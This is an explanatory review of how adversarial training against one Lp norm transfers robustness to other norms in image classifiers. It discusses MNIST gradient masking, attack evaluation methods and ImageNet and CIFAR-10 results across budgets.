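# How robustness from adversarial training in one Lp norm carries over to other norms

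## Norms, budgets and how transfer is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model get the input wrong. In image classification, it slightly changes pixel values, often too little for a person to notice. For example, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits that was 99.2% accurate on clean test images. Its accuracy fell to 6.4% under a one-step attack that could shift each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range.

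Most proposed defences against such attacks failed once somebody attacked them properly. The main exception is adversarial training, in which the network learns from new perturbed images that an attack generates throughout training. This requires a definition of a "small" perturbation, usually based on a norm, which measures the size of the whole perturbation as a single number. There are several norms, and an attacker need not keep to the one the defender trained with. Cross-norm transfer is the robustness that a network gains in one norm from training in another.

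Nearly all the measurements use three image datasets: MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixel colour images in ten classes) and ImageNet (much larger photographs, usually in a thousand classes).

### Four measures of size

A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 1,024 pixels. On the scale used here each value runs from 0 to 1, so one step of the familiar 0–255 scale is 1/255. A perturbation δ is another list of 3,072 numbers, which the attacker adds to the image. Its size can be any of the following:

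- L∞: the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.
- L2: the Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- L1: the sum of the absolute changes, Σ |δᵢ|.
- L0: the number of entries that change at all. Some work counts pixels instead, so that altering all three colours of one pixel counts once. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves it the same.

Suppose an attacker changes 100 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05 each. The perturbation has size 0.05 in L∞, 0.5 in L2, 5 in L1 and 100 in L0. Whether it counts as small depends on the budget ε, the largest size allowed. A norm and a budget together define a threat model, the set of perturbations the attacker can use. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2022) uses the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 (about 0.031) in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. The example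 perturbation is within the L1 budget, exactly at the L2 limit and over the L∞ budget.

The budgets allow quite different changes to an image. An L∞ attacker can change every value, but none by more than eight grey levels, which adds faint noise over the whole picture. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can change every value by about 2.3 levels or a single value by half its range. An L1 budget of 12 allows a change of one level in every value, or a change from 0 to 1 in twelve values, which is enough to turn four black pixels white and leave the rest of the image untouched. An L0 attacker can change a fixed number of values by any amount. Since no value can move by more than 1, changing k values gives a perturbation with an L1 norm of at most k. For this reason, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) treats an L1 attacker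 as strictly stronger than an L0 attacker with the same numerical budget.

That last argument depends on every value in the perturbed image staying between 0 and 1. This limit matters little for L∞ and L2 at the usual budgets, but it matters a good deal for L1, as Croce and Hein (2021) point out in *Mind the Box*. The L1 budget of 12 alone would let an attacker change a single value by 12, but no value can change by more than 1 within the valid range.

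### Adversarial training and PGD

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem inside another:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this formula, θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) and S for the threat model. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss as low as possible, on average over the data. The formula is not tied to a particular norm. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) uses the same objective with the constraint ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ εₚ, where the choice of p determines whether a network is L∞-trained, L2-trained or L1-trained.

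Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, tries to increase the loss. It starts from a random point in the threat model. At each iteration, it computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction and rate of change that increases the loss for each image value. It then takes a step of size α and returns to the threat model if the step has left it.

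The norm enters in the step and in the return. The best step of a given size is the vector v that maximises the inner product g · v subject to ‖v‖ ≤ α. In L∞ each entry has its own allowance, so every entry should use all of it in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ ← δ + α · sign(g)

The size of the gradient at a pixel plays no part, only its sign. In L2 all the entries draw on one shared allowance, and the best split is in proportion to the gradient:

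δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂

In L1, the same calculation puts the whole step on the single entry with the largest gradient in absolute value. This makes the attack slow, so practical L1 attacks modify the step. Returning to the allowed set is simple in the two more common norms, L∞ and L2. For L∞, the attack clips each entry of δ to the range [−ε, ε]. For L2, it multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ whenever ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε. Finally, it clips the perturbed image so that its values stay between 0 and 1.

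For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven L∞ steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, both on the 0–255 scale. After each attack, they updated the weights on the perturbed images as if these were ordinary training data. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the attack finds the exact maximum of the loss within the budget and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for a real network, but the adversarial loss fell steadily in their experiments.

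L∞ training uses many perturbed images, but no value in them differs from the original by more than eight levels. This narrow range matters for transfer because the objective does not directly constrain the network's behaviour outside S.

### How much transfer comes free

If threat model A includes every perturbation in threat model B, a network robust to all of A is also robust to all of B, and no experiment is needed to show it. It therefore helps to calculate how much of each ball (the set of perturbations within a given radius) lies inside the others.

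For any perturbation δ with d entries, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁, with equality when at most one entry is nonzero. In the other direction, ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖₂ ≤ d · ‖δ‖∞, with equality when all entries have the same magnitude. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4, so an L2 ball of radius 0.5 contains an L∞ ball of radius 0.5/55.4 ≈ 0.009, or about 2.3/255. Radii for other pairs of norms follow from the same inequalities.

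| Training ball | Largest L∞ ball inside | Largest L2 ball inside | Largest L1 ball inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| L2, 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L1, 12 | 1.0/255 | 0.217 | 12 |
| Usual budget, for comparison | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |

In the L∞ row, perfect robustness at 8/255 would guarantee robustness only within a radius of 0.031 in L2 or L1. That is a sixteenth of the usual L2 budget and nearly four hundred times smaller than the usual L1 budget of 12. Yet the L∞ ball also contains much larger perturbations. Moving every value by the full 8/255 reaches a corner of the ball, with an L2 length of 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget, and an L1 length of 96.4, eight times the L1 budget. The ball extends far along its diagonals but only 8/255 along each axis, and an L2 or L1 attacker is free to move along the axes.

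Croce and Hein note that in practice researchers choose the budgets so that no ball contains another, since otherwise robustness in several norms would reduce to robustness in one. The L1 ball would need a radius of at least 96.38 to contain the L∞ ball of radius 8/255.

At higher resolution, containment between norm balls mostly guarantees less robustness transfer. Singh and colleagues test ImageNet models on 224 × 224 images, which have 150,528 values each, with budgets of 4/255 in L∞, 2 in L2 and 75 in L1. The largest L2 ball inside the L∞ ball has a radius of 0.016, less than 1% of the L2 budget. The largest inside the L1 ball has a radius of about 0.19, roughly a tenth of the L2 budget, compared with over two fifths on CIFAR-10.

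Even these modest guarantees assume a network that resists every perturbation in its training ball on every image. An adversarially trained network resists known attacks on only some images, with no proof that other attacks would fail on those images. At the usual budgets, containment therefore guarantees almost nothing, and any larger transfer has to be measured experimentally. In Croce and Hein's experiments, an L∞-trained network did show larger transfer, keeping 59.7% accuracy at the full L2 budget of 0.5.

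### Reading a transfer figure

A score of 59.7% is hard to judge without a floor and a reference. The floor is the score of an undefended network of the same kind under the same attack, and the reference is the score of a network trained in the tested norm.

At the usual budgets the floor is often close to zero and easy to forget, but it can be much higher. In a test of attacks outside the Lp family, Croce and Hein compared a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with several adversarially trained ones. The undefended network kept 0.1% accuracy under an L0 attack. Under an attack that adds artificial fog, optimised to mislead, it kept 47.3%, while the L∞-trained network kept 36.0%. That 36.0% would look like respectable transfer on its own, but it is below the floor, so the training appears to have done harm.

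The L2 reference in that study is 68.7%, from the same small network (a PreAct ResNet-18) trained against L2 attacks, so the L∞-trained network scores nine points lower. The references for the other two norms are 48.1% for L∞ and 59.5% for L1. They differ because the budgets are conventions, not designed to be equally hard. A network with 55% in L2 and 45% in L∞ is therefore weaker in L2 relative to what training can achieve.

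The reference network must also match in architecture and training data. The strongest L2-trained network that Croce and Hein test reaches 81.7%, but it is far larger and was trained with extra images. Compared with it, the small L∞-trained network would seem to lose 22 points, and more than half of that gap would be unrelated to the norms. A weak reference is also misleading, because almost any transfer looks good next to it. For example, an L1-trained CIFAR-10 network of Maini and colleagues kept only 7.9% accuracy at its own training budget.

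Measured robustness also depends on the attack. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Some of these images may well have harmful perturbations that the attack did not find, so the figure is an upper bound on true robustness. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust MNIST network with 40 steps of PGD from one starting point, its accuracy was 93.2%; with 100 steps and 20 starting points, the same network's accuracy was 89.3%. This matters for transfer because a weak attack in the unseen norm can produce the same high robust accuracy as real transfer.

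Reported robust accuracy can be much too high. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-tested 49 published models, mostly in the norm they were trained for. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight.

The tool they built for this, AutoAttack, has become the standard test. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four:

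- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls, maximising the usual cross-entropy loss;
- the same method with a loss that does not change when a network scales up its outputs, since extreme confidence can shrink the cross-entropy gradient to zero;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, a random search that needs the network's output scores but no gradients.

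AutoAttack combines different attacks because any one of them can fail badly. One of the 49 models kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0.00% under the second. The original version covered L∞ and L2, and Croce and Hein added L1 a year later. AutoAttack's results are still upper bounds on robust accuracy. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists each model's AutoAttack accuracy beside the lowest accuracy known from any attack.

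A decision-based attack uses only the predicted label, which is less information than Square Attack uses. The Boundary Attack, for example, starts from an image that the network misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Such attacks need many queries, but they don't depend on informative gradients. This matters because L∞ training can itself spoil the gradients that attacks in other norms rely on, a problem called gradient masking, which Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found on MNIST in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*.

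Some studies report union robustness, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under all the attacks in several threat models. Tramèr and Boneh define the corresponding error rate using an attacker who picks the most effective norm for each image. They consider this the more natural measure for security than an average over norms, which can look good even when the model has little or no robustness in one norm. Union robustness can never exceed the lowest of the separate scores, and it can be well below it if different attacks succeed on different images. For example, a model that scores 60% in each of three norms could have a union robustness anywhere from zero to 60%.

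Union robustness also measures what a single network can achieve when its training covers all the norms. On CIFAR-10, one such network from Maini and colleagues reached robust accuracies of 48.0% in L∞ (budget 0.03), 64.3% in L2 (budget 0.5) and 53.0% in L1 (budget 12), and 47.0% in the union. Croce and Hein later raised the union figure to 51.2% by fine-tuning a much larger network.

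## MNIST, 2017 to 2019: apparent transfer that stronger attacks removed

Early evidence for cross-norm transfer looked strong. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against L∞ attacks with a budget of 0.3 and then, in a side experiment, attacked it in L2. They ran PGD for 100 steps of length 2.5ε/100, where ε is the L2 budget, which is enough to reach the edge of the L2 ball from any starting point inside it. Accuracy stayed high even at an L2 budget of 4.5, and they concluded that the network had "significant resistance" to L2 perturbations too.

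An L2 budget of 4.5 is surprisingly large for MNIST. An image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, nearly all of them black (0) or white (1), and this budget lets an attacker turn 20 black pixels fully white. Perfect L∞ robustness at 0.3 would guarantee L2 robustness only up to 0.3, so the network appeared to withstand perturbations fifteen times as large as the guarantee. The paper also showed some images with L2 perturbations of up to 4 and noted that people could misread them too. If an attack has enough budget to redraw the digit but can't change the prediction, the attack is more likely to be weak than the network to be robust.

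For a while, other researchers accepted the result. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018), which proposes networks designed for L2 robustness, uses Mądry's L∞-trained networks as the best available competitors in L2. Its authors knew of only one paper on L2 training, from Mądry's own laboratory, which had reported that L2 training gave less L2 robustness than L∞ training did.

### Attacks that did not need the network's gradients

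Mądry's group had published the MNIST network with a public challenge to break it, under the rule that no pixel could change by more than 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the rule. They used the elastic-net attack (EAD), which looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

Here f measures how far a network is from giving a wrong answer by a chosen margin κ, and c and β set the weights of f and the L1 term. With β = 0, the attack reduces to Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. A larger κ makes the perturbed image more likely to fool other networks as well, but requires a larger perturbation.

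Sharma and Chen needed this last property because they never computed a gradient on the defended network. They built their perturbations on three undefended networks of the same architecture, then tested the perturbed images on the defended one. On 1,000 test images, with κ = 30 and β = 0.01 (the largest β they tried, and the most successful), the attack fooled the defended network 94.5% of the time. The successful perturbations averaged 4.19 in L2 and 34.3 in L1. With β = 0 and the same κ, the success rate was 71.3%. L∞ attacks transferred from the same undefended networks could also succeed almost every time, but only with a budget of 0.8. Those perturbations averaged 13.3 in L2 and covered the whole picture in visible noise.

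These L1 sizes are too large to compare with the L1 budget of 10 in later work. The average L2 size, however, was 4.19, which is below 4.5, the budget at which PGD had left accuracy high, so the L2 claim was already in doubt a few months after it appeared. Sharma and Chen instead concluded that L∞ alone is a poor measure of visible distortion. They also tried to fix this by training with a larger L∞ budget, but training failed at 0.4 and above. Accuracy was about 11% on both clean and perturbed images, roughly what a network would get by predicting the same digit every time.

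Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested the same published network much more thoroughly, running many attacks in each norm and keeping the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each image. They included the decision-based Boundary Attack for L2 and devised another decision-based attack, the Pointwise Attack, for L0. The Pointwise Attack adds random black and white pixels until the network misclassifies the image, then repeatedly goes through the changed pixels and restores any that it can without undoing the mistake.

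The results below give the median L2 perturbation needed to fool each network, followed by its accuracy with an L2 budget of 1.5.

| L2 attack | L∞-trained network | Undefended network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4.8 / 88% | 1.1 / 13% |
| PGD with numerically estimated gradients | 3.4 / 88% | 1.1 / 37% |
| Perturbations transferred from another network | 3.7 / 94% | 1.1 / 14% |
| Pointwise Attack | 1.9 / 71% | 3.4 / 91% |
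| Boundary Attack | 1.4 / 37% | 1.2 / 21% |
| Best of all L2 attacks, per image | 1.4 / 35% | 1.1 / 8% |

PGD needed a perturbation more than four times as large in L2 to fool the L∞-trained network as to fool the undefended one. The Boundary Attack removed most of that advantage. Even the Pointwise Attack, which does not try to keep the L2 size small and was one of the weaker attacks on the undefended network, beat every gradient attack on the L∞-trained one. The median for transferred perturbations was 3.7, roughly in line with Sharma and Chen's average of 4.19. Their approach had exposed the problem but still overstated how large a perturbation an attacker needed.

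The L∞-trained network was less robust to L0 attacks than the undefended one. Changing four pixels was enough to fool it on half the images, and its accuracy fell to zero when up to 12 could be changed. For the undefended network, the median was nine pixels, and accuracy was still 19% at 12. Random salt-and-pepper noise, which doesn't search for the best pixels, gave the same ranking, with medians of 13.5 pixels for the L∞-trained network and 44 for the undefended one. Neither attack uses gradients, so this weakness is real.

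Schott and colleagues conclude that the L2 and L0 perturbations needed to fool this network are as small as for undefended ones. That is a little harsh for L2, since the network kept 35% accuracy at a budget of 1.5, well above the undefended network's 8%. But 35% is still poor compared with the 53% kept under the same test by a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image. The generative model that Schott and colleagues propose kept 80%.

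Mądry's group ran the Boundary Attack on their own network and revised their paper to say that PGD had overestimated the network's L2 robustness and that the network was "significantly more brittle" than it had seemed. They maintain that it is still more robust in L2 than a standard network, and Schott's figures at an L2 perturbation size of 1.5 are consistent with this.

### Threshold filters

None of this explained why PGD failed in L2 but worked in L∞. One proposed explanation was that adversarial training makes gradients very small, but that should have hampered the L∞ attack too. Tramèr and Boneh found a better explanation in the network's first layer.

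The layer has 32 filters, each of which would normally compute a weighted sum over a small patch of the image. Mądry and colleagues had already noticed that their L∞-trained networks used only three of the 32, and that each of these had a single nonzero weight. A filter with one weight does nothing but rescale a pixel. A ReLU follows it, the function that replaces negative values by zero, so the output for a pixel of brightness x is

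z = ReLU(α(x − t)), with α > 0

This is a threshold filter, which outputs zero for every pixel darker than t and rises linearly above it. Tramèr and Boneh found thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7. In one of Mądry's networks, two of the three filters had a threshold of 0.3, with slopes α of about 0.6 and 1.34, and the third had a threshold of 0.7 and a slope of about 0.86. The network learned these filters during training against L∞ attacks with a budget of 0.3.

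The three threshold filters work very well as an L∞ defence. An attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, where all three filters still output zero, so changing the black background achieves almost nothing. A white pixel can fall only to 0.7, where the two filters with the lower threshold remain active. The loss within the L∞ ball is therefore flat but smooth, and PGD still works there. As a check, Tramèr and Boneh ran a decision-based L∞ attack, which left accuracy at 98.5%, while PGD reduced it to 91.1%.

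An L2 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn four black pixels fully white, because √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2. An L1 attacker with a budget of 10 can turn ten fully white. Each new white pixel raises the outputs of the three filters from zero to 0.42, 0.94 and 0.26, just as a pixel in a real pen stroke would. But the derivative dz/dx is zero below the threshold, so at the starting image the gradient through these filters is zero for every black pixel, including the four that would change the prediction if they were white.

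L2 PGD still changes the image, because it rescales any gradient to a full-length step, and some gradient still passes through the pixels that are already white and through the remaining filters, which have very small weights. If the attack spreads its L2 budget of 2 evenly over the image, each pixel moves by 2/28 ≈ 0.07, well below the threshold of 0.3. To cross the threshold, the attack must concentrate its budget on a few dozen pixels or fewer, but the gradient contains almost no information about which black pixels are worth changing.

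This is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them. Tramèr and Boneh confirmed this by plotting the loss around individual test images, along the direction PGD chose and the direction a decision-based attack found. The loss was flat and then rose abruptly, and the successful direction was at right angles to PGD's. This flatness probably also explains why numerically estimated gradients helped Schott and colleagues so little. Those estimates come from changing a pixel slightly and measuring how much the output changes, which is not at all where the surface is flat.

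Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST networks in each of the three norms, using Mądry's architecture, and compared the two kinds of attack on 1,000 test images. Their L1 gradient attack is their own variant of PGD, which changes many pixels per step instead of one. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Network | L2 = 2, PGD | L2 = 2, Boundary Attack | L1 = 10, gradient attack | L1 = 10, Pointwise Attack |
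|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 11.0 | 31.0 | 13.0 | 72.1 |
| L∞-trained | 78.1 | 14.0 | 66.9 | 15.0 |
| L2-trained | 74.7 | 81.7 | 70.4 | 89.7 |
| L1-trained | 53.0 | 69.7 | 78.6 | 91.6 |

The gradient attack is stronger on three of the four networks, as expected, since it uses more information. On the L∞-trained network, the other attack is stronger, by 64 points in L2 and 52 in L1. Carlini and Wagner's attack, a better gradient method, made no difference and left L2 accuracy at 78.4%.

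The table also explains the odd belief that L∞ training was the best route to L2 robustness. The L∞-trained network beats the L2-trained one under PGD, 78.1% to 74.7%, but loses by 68 points under the Boundary Attack. Long gradient attacks may get past some of the masking. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) compares an MNIST network trained on L2 attacks with Mądry's L∞-trained one, using gradient attacks that include a version of Carlini and Wagner's with up to 10,000 iterations in each of nine rounds. The L2-trained network was more robust at every L2 budget tested.

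### How much transfer was left

With every attack counted, and the worst result taken for each image, Tramèr and Boneh obtained the following accuracies in per cent:

| Network | Clean | L∞ = 0.3 | L2 = 2 | L1 = 10 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.4 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 12.4 | 0.0 |
| L∞-trained | 99.1 | 91.1 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 6.8 |
| L2-trained | 98.5 | 0.4 | 71.8 | 68.0 | 0.4 |
| L1-trained | 98.9 | 0.0 | 50.6 | 78.5 | 0.0 |
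| All three norms, average loss | 97.3 | 76.7 | 58.3 | 53.9 | 49.9 |
| All three norms, worst attack | 97.2 | 71.7 | 56.0 | 62.6 | 52.4 |

The L∞-trained network keeps 11.3% accuracy under L2 attack and 12.1% under L1 attack, compared with 8.5% and 12.4% for the undefended network. Each figure comes from only 1,000 images and has a standard error of about one point, so the L1 transfer is indistinguishable from zero and the L2 transfer is at best a few points. Schott's L2 result was a larger gain, 27 points over the undefended network, but at a budget of 1.5 instead of 2. A budget of 1.5 lets an attacker turn only two black pixels fully white, while a budget of 2 allows four, so the smaller budget probably explains some of the difference. The comparison is loose, though, because the two studies attacked different networks.

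Between L1 and L2, by contrast, transfer on MNIST is strong. The L2-trained network keeps 68.0% accuracy under L1 attacks, about ten points less than the L1-trained network. The gap is wider in the other direction, where the L1-trained network keeps 50.6% under L2 attacks, compared with 71.8% for the L2-trained network. Both networks have almost no L∞ robustness, because the L∞ budget allows much larger perturbations than they were trained on. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a perturbation of length 8.4 in L2 and 235 in L1, while the training budgets were 2 in L2 and 10 in L1.

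Schott and colleagues described Mądry's network as overfitting the L∞ norm. Tramèr and Boneh consider this somewhat unfair, because the network does what it was trained to do. Their objection seems right, since the training objective doesn't constrain how the network responds when a single pixel goes from 0 to 1, and the threshold filters exploit this.

### Training on all three norms

Tramèr and Boneh added the missing constraint by training one network on the average loss over L∞, L2 and L1 attacks and another on whichever attack was worst for each image. The two networks reached 49.9% and 52.4% union robustness, far better than any network trained in a single norm. But separate networks reach at least 71.8% in their own norms, so if there were no trade-off between the norms, a single network could in principle reach about 72% in the union.

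Gradient masking again explains part of the shortfall. Both networks learned threshold filters to resist the L∞ attacks, and these filters masked the gradients at black pixels, which weakened the L2 and L1 attacks used in training. Because those attacks failed to exploit the remaining weakness, training did not correct it. In the network trained on the worst attack, L2 accuracy was 75.7% under PGD and 59.7% under the Boundary Attack. Some researchers had previously believed that adversarial training with a strong attack such as PGD was safe from masking.

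The networks trained on L2 or L1 attacks alone did not learn the threshold filters that mask gradients. The L∞-trained network, which did, has a lower loss against L2 and L1 gradient attacks than the networks trained on those attacks, so the latter reached a worse solution by their own training objective. Their robustness is real, however, since decision-based attacks did no better against them than gradient attacks. Tramèr and Boneh find it surprising that training stops at this worse solution and don't explain why. A reasonable guess is that gradient descent rarely finds threshold filters unless L∞ attacks push the network towards them. To address masking, they suggest training on decision-based attacks, which is very slow, or using methods that prove robustness, which so far guarantee much less than adversarial training appears to deliver.

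### Why MNIST, and how far this applies elsewhere

Threshold filters are useful only if they preserve the image. They preserve MNIST digits because almost every pixel is near 0 or 1, so few pixels have values close to a threshold of 0.3 or 0.7. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that even without adversarial training, rounding every pixel to black or white before an ordinary network gives L∞ robustness similar to that of Mądry's network. Both defences are equally narrow. In the same paper, rotating the digits by 20°, running an L∞ attack and then flipping five random pixels per image reduced the accuracy of both networks to below 50%.

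The thresholds are also closely tuned to the training budget. In Schott's tests, the median L∞ perturbation needed to fool Mądry's network was 0.34, just above the 0.3 used in training, and Mądry and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply just past 0.3. The decline was smoother on CIFAR-10.

Pixel values in a colour photograph are spread over the whole range, so many pixels will lie close to any threshold the network uses. A small L∞ change can push them across it, and the network loses all image information below the threshold. Photographs also lack a large uniform background on which the gradient could vanish. This fits Tramèr and Boneh's measurements on an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, where gradient attacks in L1 were much stronger than the Pointwise Attack, as is normal. The MNIST figures are therefore a poor guide to how much L∞ training helps in L2 on photographs. They would probably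 be a better guide for scanned text or line drawings, whose pixels are also nearly binary. Gradient masking can still occur on photographs, and training against L1 attacks is especially prone to it, but this particular mechanism needs something like MNIST's black background.

### Checks that expose masking

The most direct check for gradient masking is to run an attack that needs no gradients in every norm under test and compare its results with those of a gradient attack. If a decision-based attack beats a well-tuned gradient attack, that is a clear sign of masking. If it doesn't, masking is still possible, because the decision-based attack may just be weak. On the undefended MNIST network, for example, the Pointwise Attack left L1 accuracy at 72.1%, while the gradient attack reduced it to 13.0%. AutoAttack includes such a check, since its Square Attack needs no gradients.

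Testing the defended network with perturbations made on an undefended one is a second check that takes little compute. These perturbations will usually be larger than necessary, as Sharma and Chen's were, but if they fool the defended network at a budget where PGD fails, PGD has missed adversarial examples within that budget.

Raising the attack budget further also helps to test apparent robustness. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, and on MNIST an L2 budget of at most 14 is enough to do the same. No network can recognise a digit in a grey square, so accuracy should fall to chance by that budget. It should normally do so long before, once people can no longer read the digit either. This alone made Mądry's L2 curve look suspicious at a budget of 4.5.

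Running an attack for more iterations can also reveal that a network is less robust than it first appeared. In *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, the measured robustness of the L∞-trained MNIST network kept falling when the L2 attack ran beyond 10,000 iterations, while that of the paper's own models held steady. Robustness figures should be reported only once they stop falling with more iterations.

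Finally, an image should count as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. Tramèr and Boneh ran three L1 attacks on the MNIST network trained on the average loss over three norms. Accuracy was 66.3%, 62.4% and 68.6% under the separate attacks, but the network classified only 53.9% of the images correctly under all three.

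## ImageNet and CIFAR-10, 2019: how the budget changes the answer

Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST results use one budget per norm. In May 2019, Kang, Sun and colleagues argued in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* that a single budget is not enough to show whether robustness transfers. They measured transfer over a range of budgets, on images much larger than MNIST's.

### A grid of budgets

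They trained ResNet-50 networks, a standard convolutional design, on every tenth class of ImageNet (100 classes) at 224 × 224 pixels. They trained a separate network for each attack and budget, doubling the budget each time:

| Norm | Smallest budget | Largest budget | Number of budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1/255 | 32/255 | 6 |
| L2 | 0.59 | 18.8 | 6 |
| L1 | 37.5 | 2,400 | 7 |

They added 13 attacks from outside the Lp family: six that alter the frequency coefficients used in JPEG compression and seven that warp the image elastically. This brought the total to 32. They ran each attack on every trained network, which gave about a thousand accuracies.

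All the attacks were targeted, meaning the attacker had to make the network predict a particular wrong class, drawn at random from the 99 available. In training, the attack took ten steps for most types, with a budget drawn at random between zero and the network's maximum. In testing, it took 50 steps at the full budget.

A budget of 4/255 in L∞ and one of 4.7 in L2 have no common unit, so Kang and colleagues tied each range to its effect on trained networks. They set two rules:

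- At the smallest budget, an adversarially trained network should be about as accurate as one trained on unattacked images.
- At the largest budget, the attack should either reduce accuracy substantially despite adversarial training or distort the images enough to confuse people.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up from the same group, gave these rules numerical thresholds. The minimum budget is the largest value at which an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack stays within 3 points of the 87% that an ordinary network reaches on clean images. The maximum budget is the smallest value that either reduces an adversarially trained network's accuracy below 25% or confuses people.

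In an appendix to the first paper, Kang and colleagues deliberately used a poor range of budgets, removing the small ones for the L1, JPEG and elastic attacks and the large ones for L∞ and L2. In the reduced grid, L1 looks like a stronger attack than L∞, L2 and JPEG, and training on other attacks seems to give almost no protection against elastic warping. Both impressions disappear in the full grid. The two grids differ only in which accuracies they show, so a paper that reports one L1 budget and one L∞ budget could easily create the same impression by accident.

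### Is L2 training better than L∞ training?

Even with a well-chosen range of budgets, doubling an L2 budget may strengthen the attack by a different amount than doubling an L∞ budget. Kang and colleagues therefore drew only conclusions that would hold regardless of how attack strength grows with the budget.

The most important of these concerns the choice of training norm. Kang and colleagues compared networks trained in L∞ at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16/255 with networks trained in L2 at 1.2, 2.4, 4.7, 9.4 and 18.8. At every budget where L∞ training was useful, the L2-trained networks had slightly lower accuracy under L∞ attacks and higher accuracy under all the other attacks. They call L2 training "weakly better".

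Rescaling the budgets can't overturn this result, because each column of the grid applies one fixed attack to all the networks, and relabeling that attack's budget doesn't change the accuracies. The result requires only that for each useful L∞-trained network, some L2-trained network does nearly as well against L∞ attacks and better against other attacks. An L2 training budget of 4.7 therefore doesn't have to be equivalent to an L∞ budget of 4/255.

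Containment explains part of why L2 training generalises better here, so the result alone doesn't show that it has a deeper advantage. At this image size, an L2 ball of radius 1.2 contains an L∞ ball of radius 0.77/255, which is 77% of the L∞ budget in the same pair. The proportion is the same for all five pairs. The L∞ ball, however, contains an L2 ball with only a third of 1% of the paired L2 budget. The L2-trained networks were thus trained against much of the set of perturbations available to an L∞ attacker, while the L∞-trained networks had no comparable coverage of L2 perturbations.

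The first paper shows its accuracies only as a coloured grid, but the follow-up gives numbers for newly trained networks of the same kind. The follow-up scores a network against an attack by adding up the network's accuracy at six test budgets, dividing by the sum of the best accuracy that training on that attack achieved at each budget, and multiplying by 100. A score of 100 means that the network matches the total accuracy of the best networks trained on that attack, chosen separately for each budget.

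| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | L∞ score | L2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 |
| L∞, 1/255 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 |
| L∞, 2/255 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 |
| L∞, 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 |
| L∞, 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 |
| L2, 0.59 | 86.6 | 38.0 | 49.4 |
| L2, 1.2 | 85.9 | 49.7 | 60.1 |
| L2, 2.4 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 71.6 |
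| L2, 4.7 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 |
| L2, 18.8 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 |

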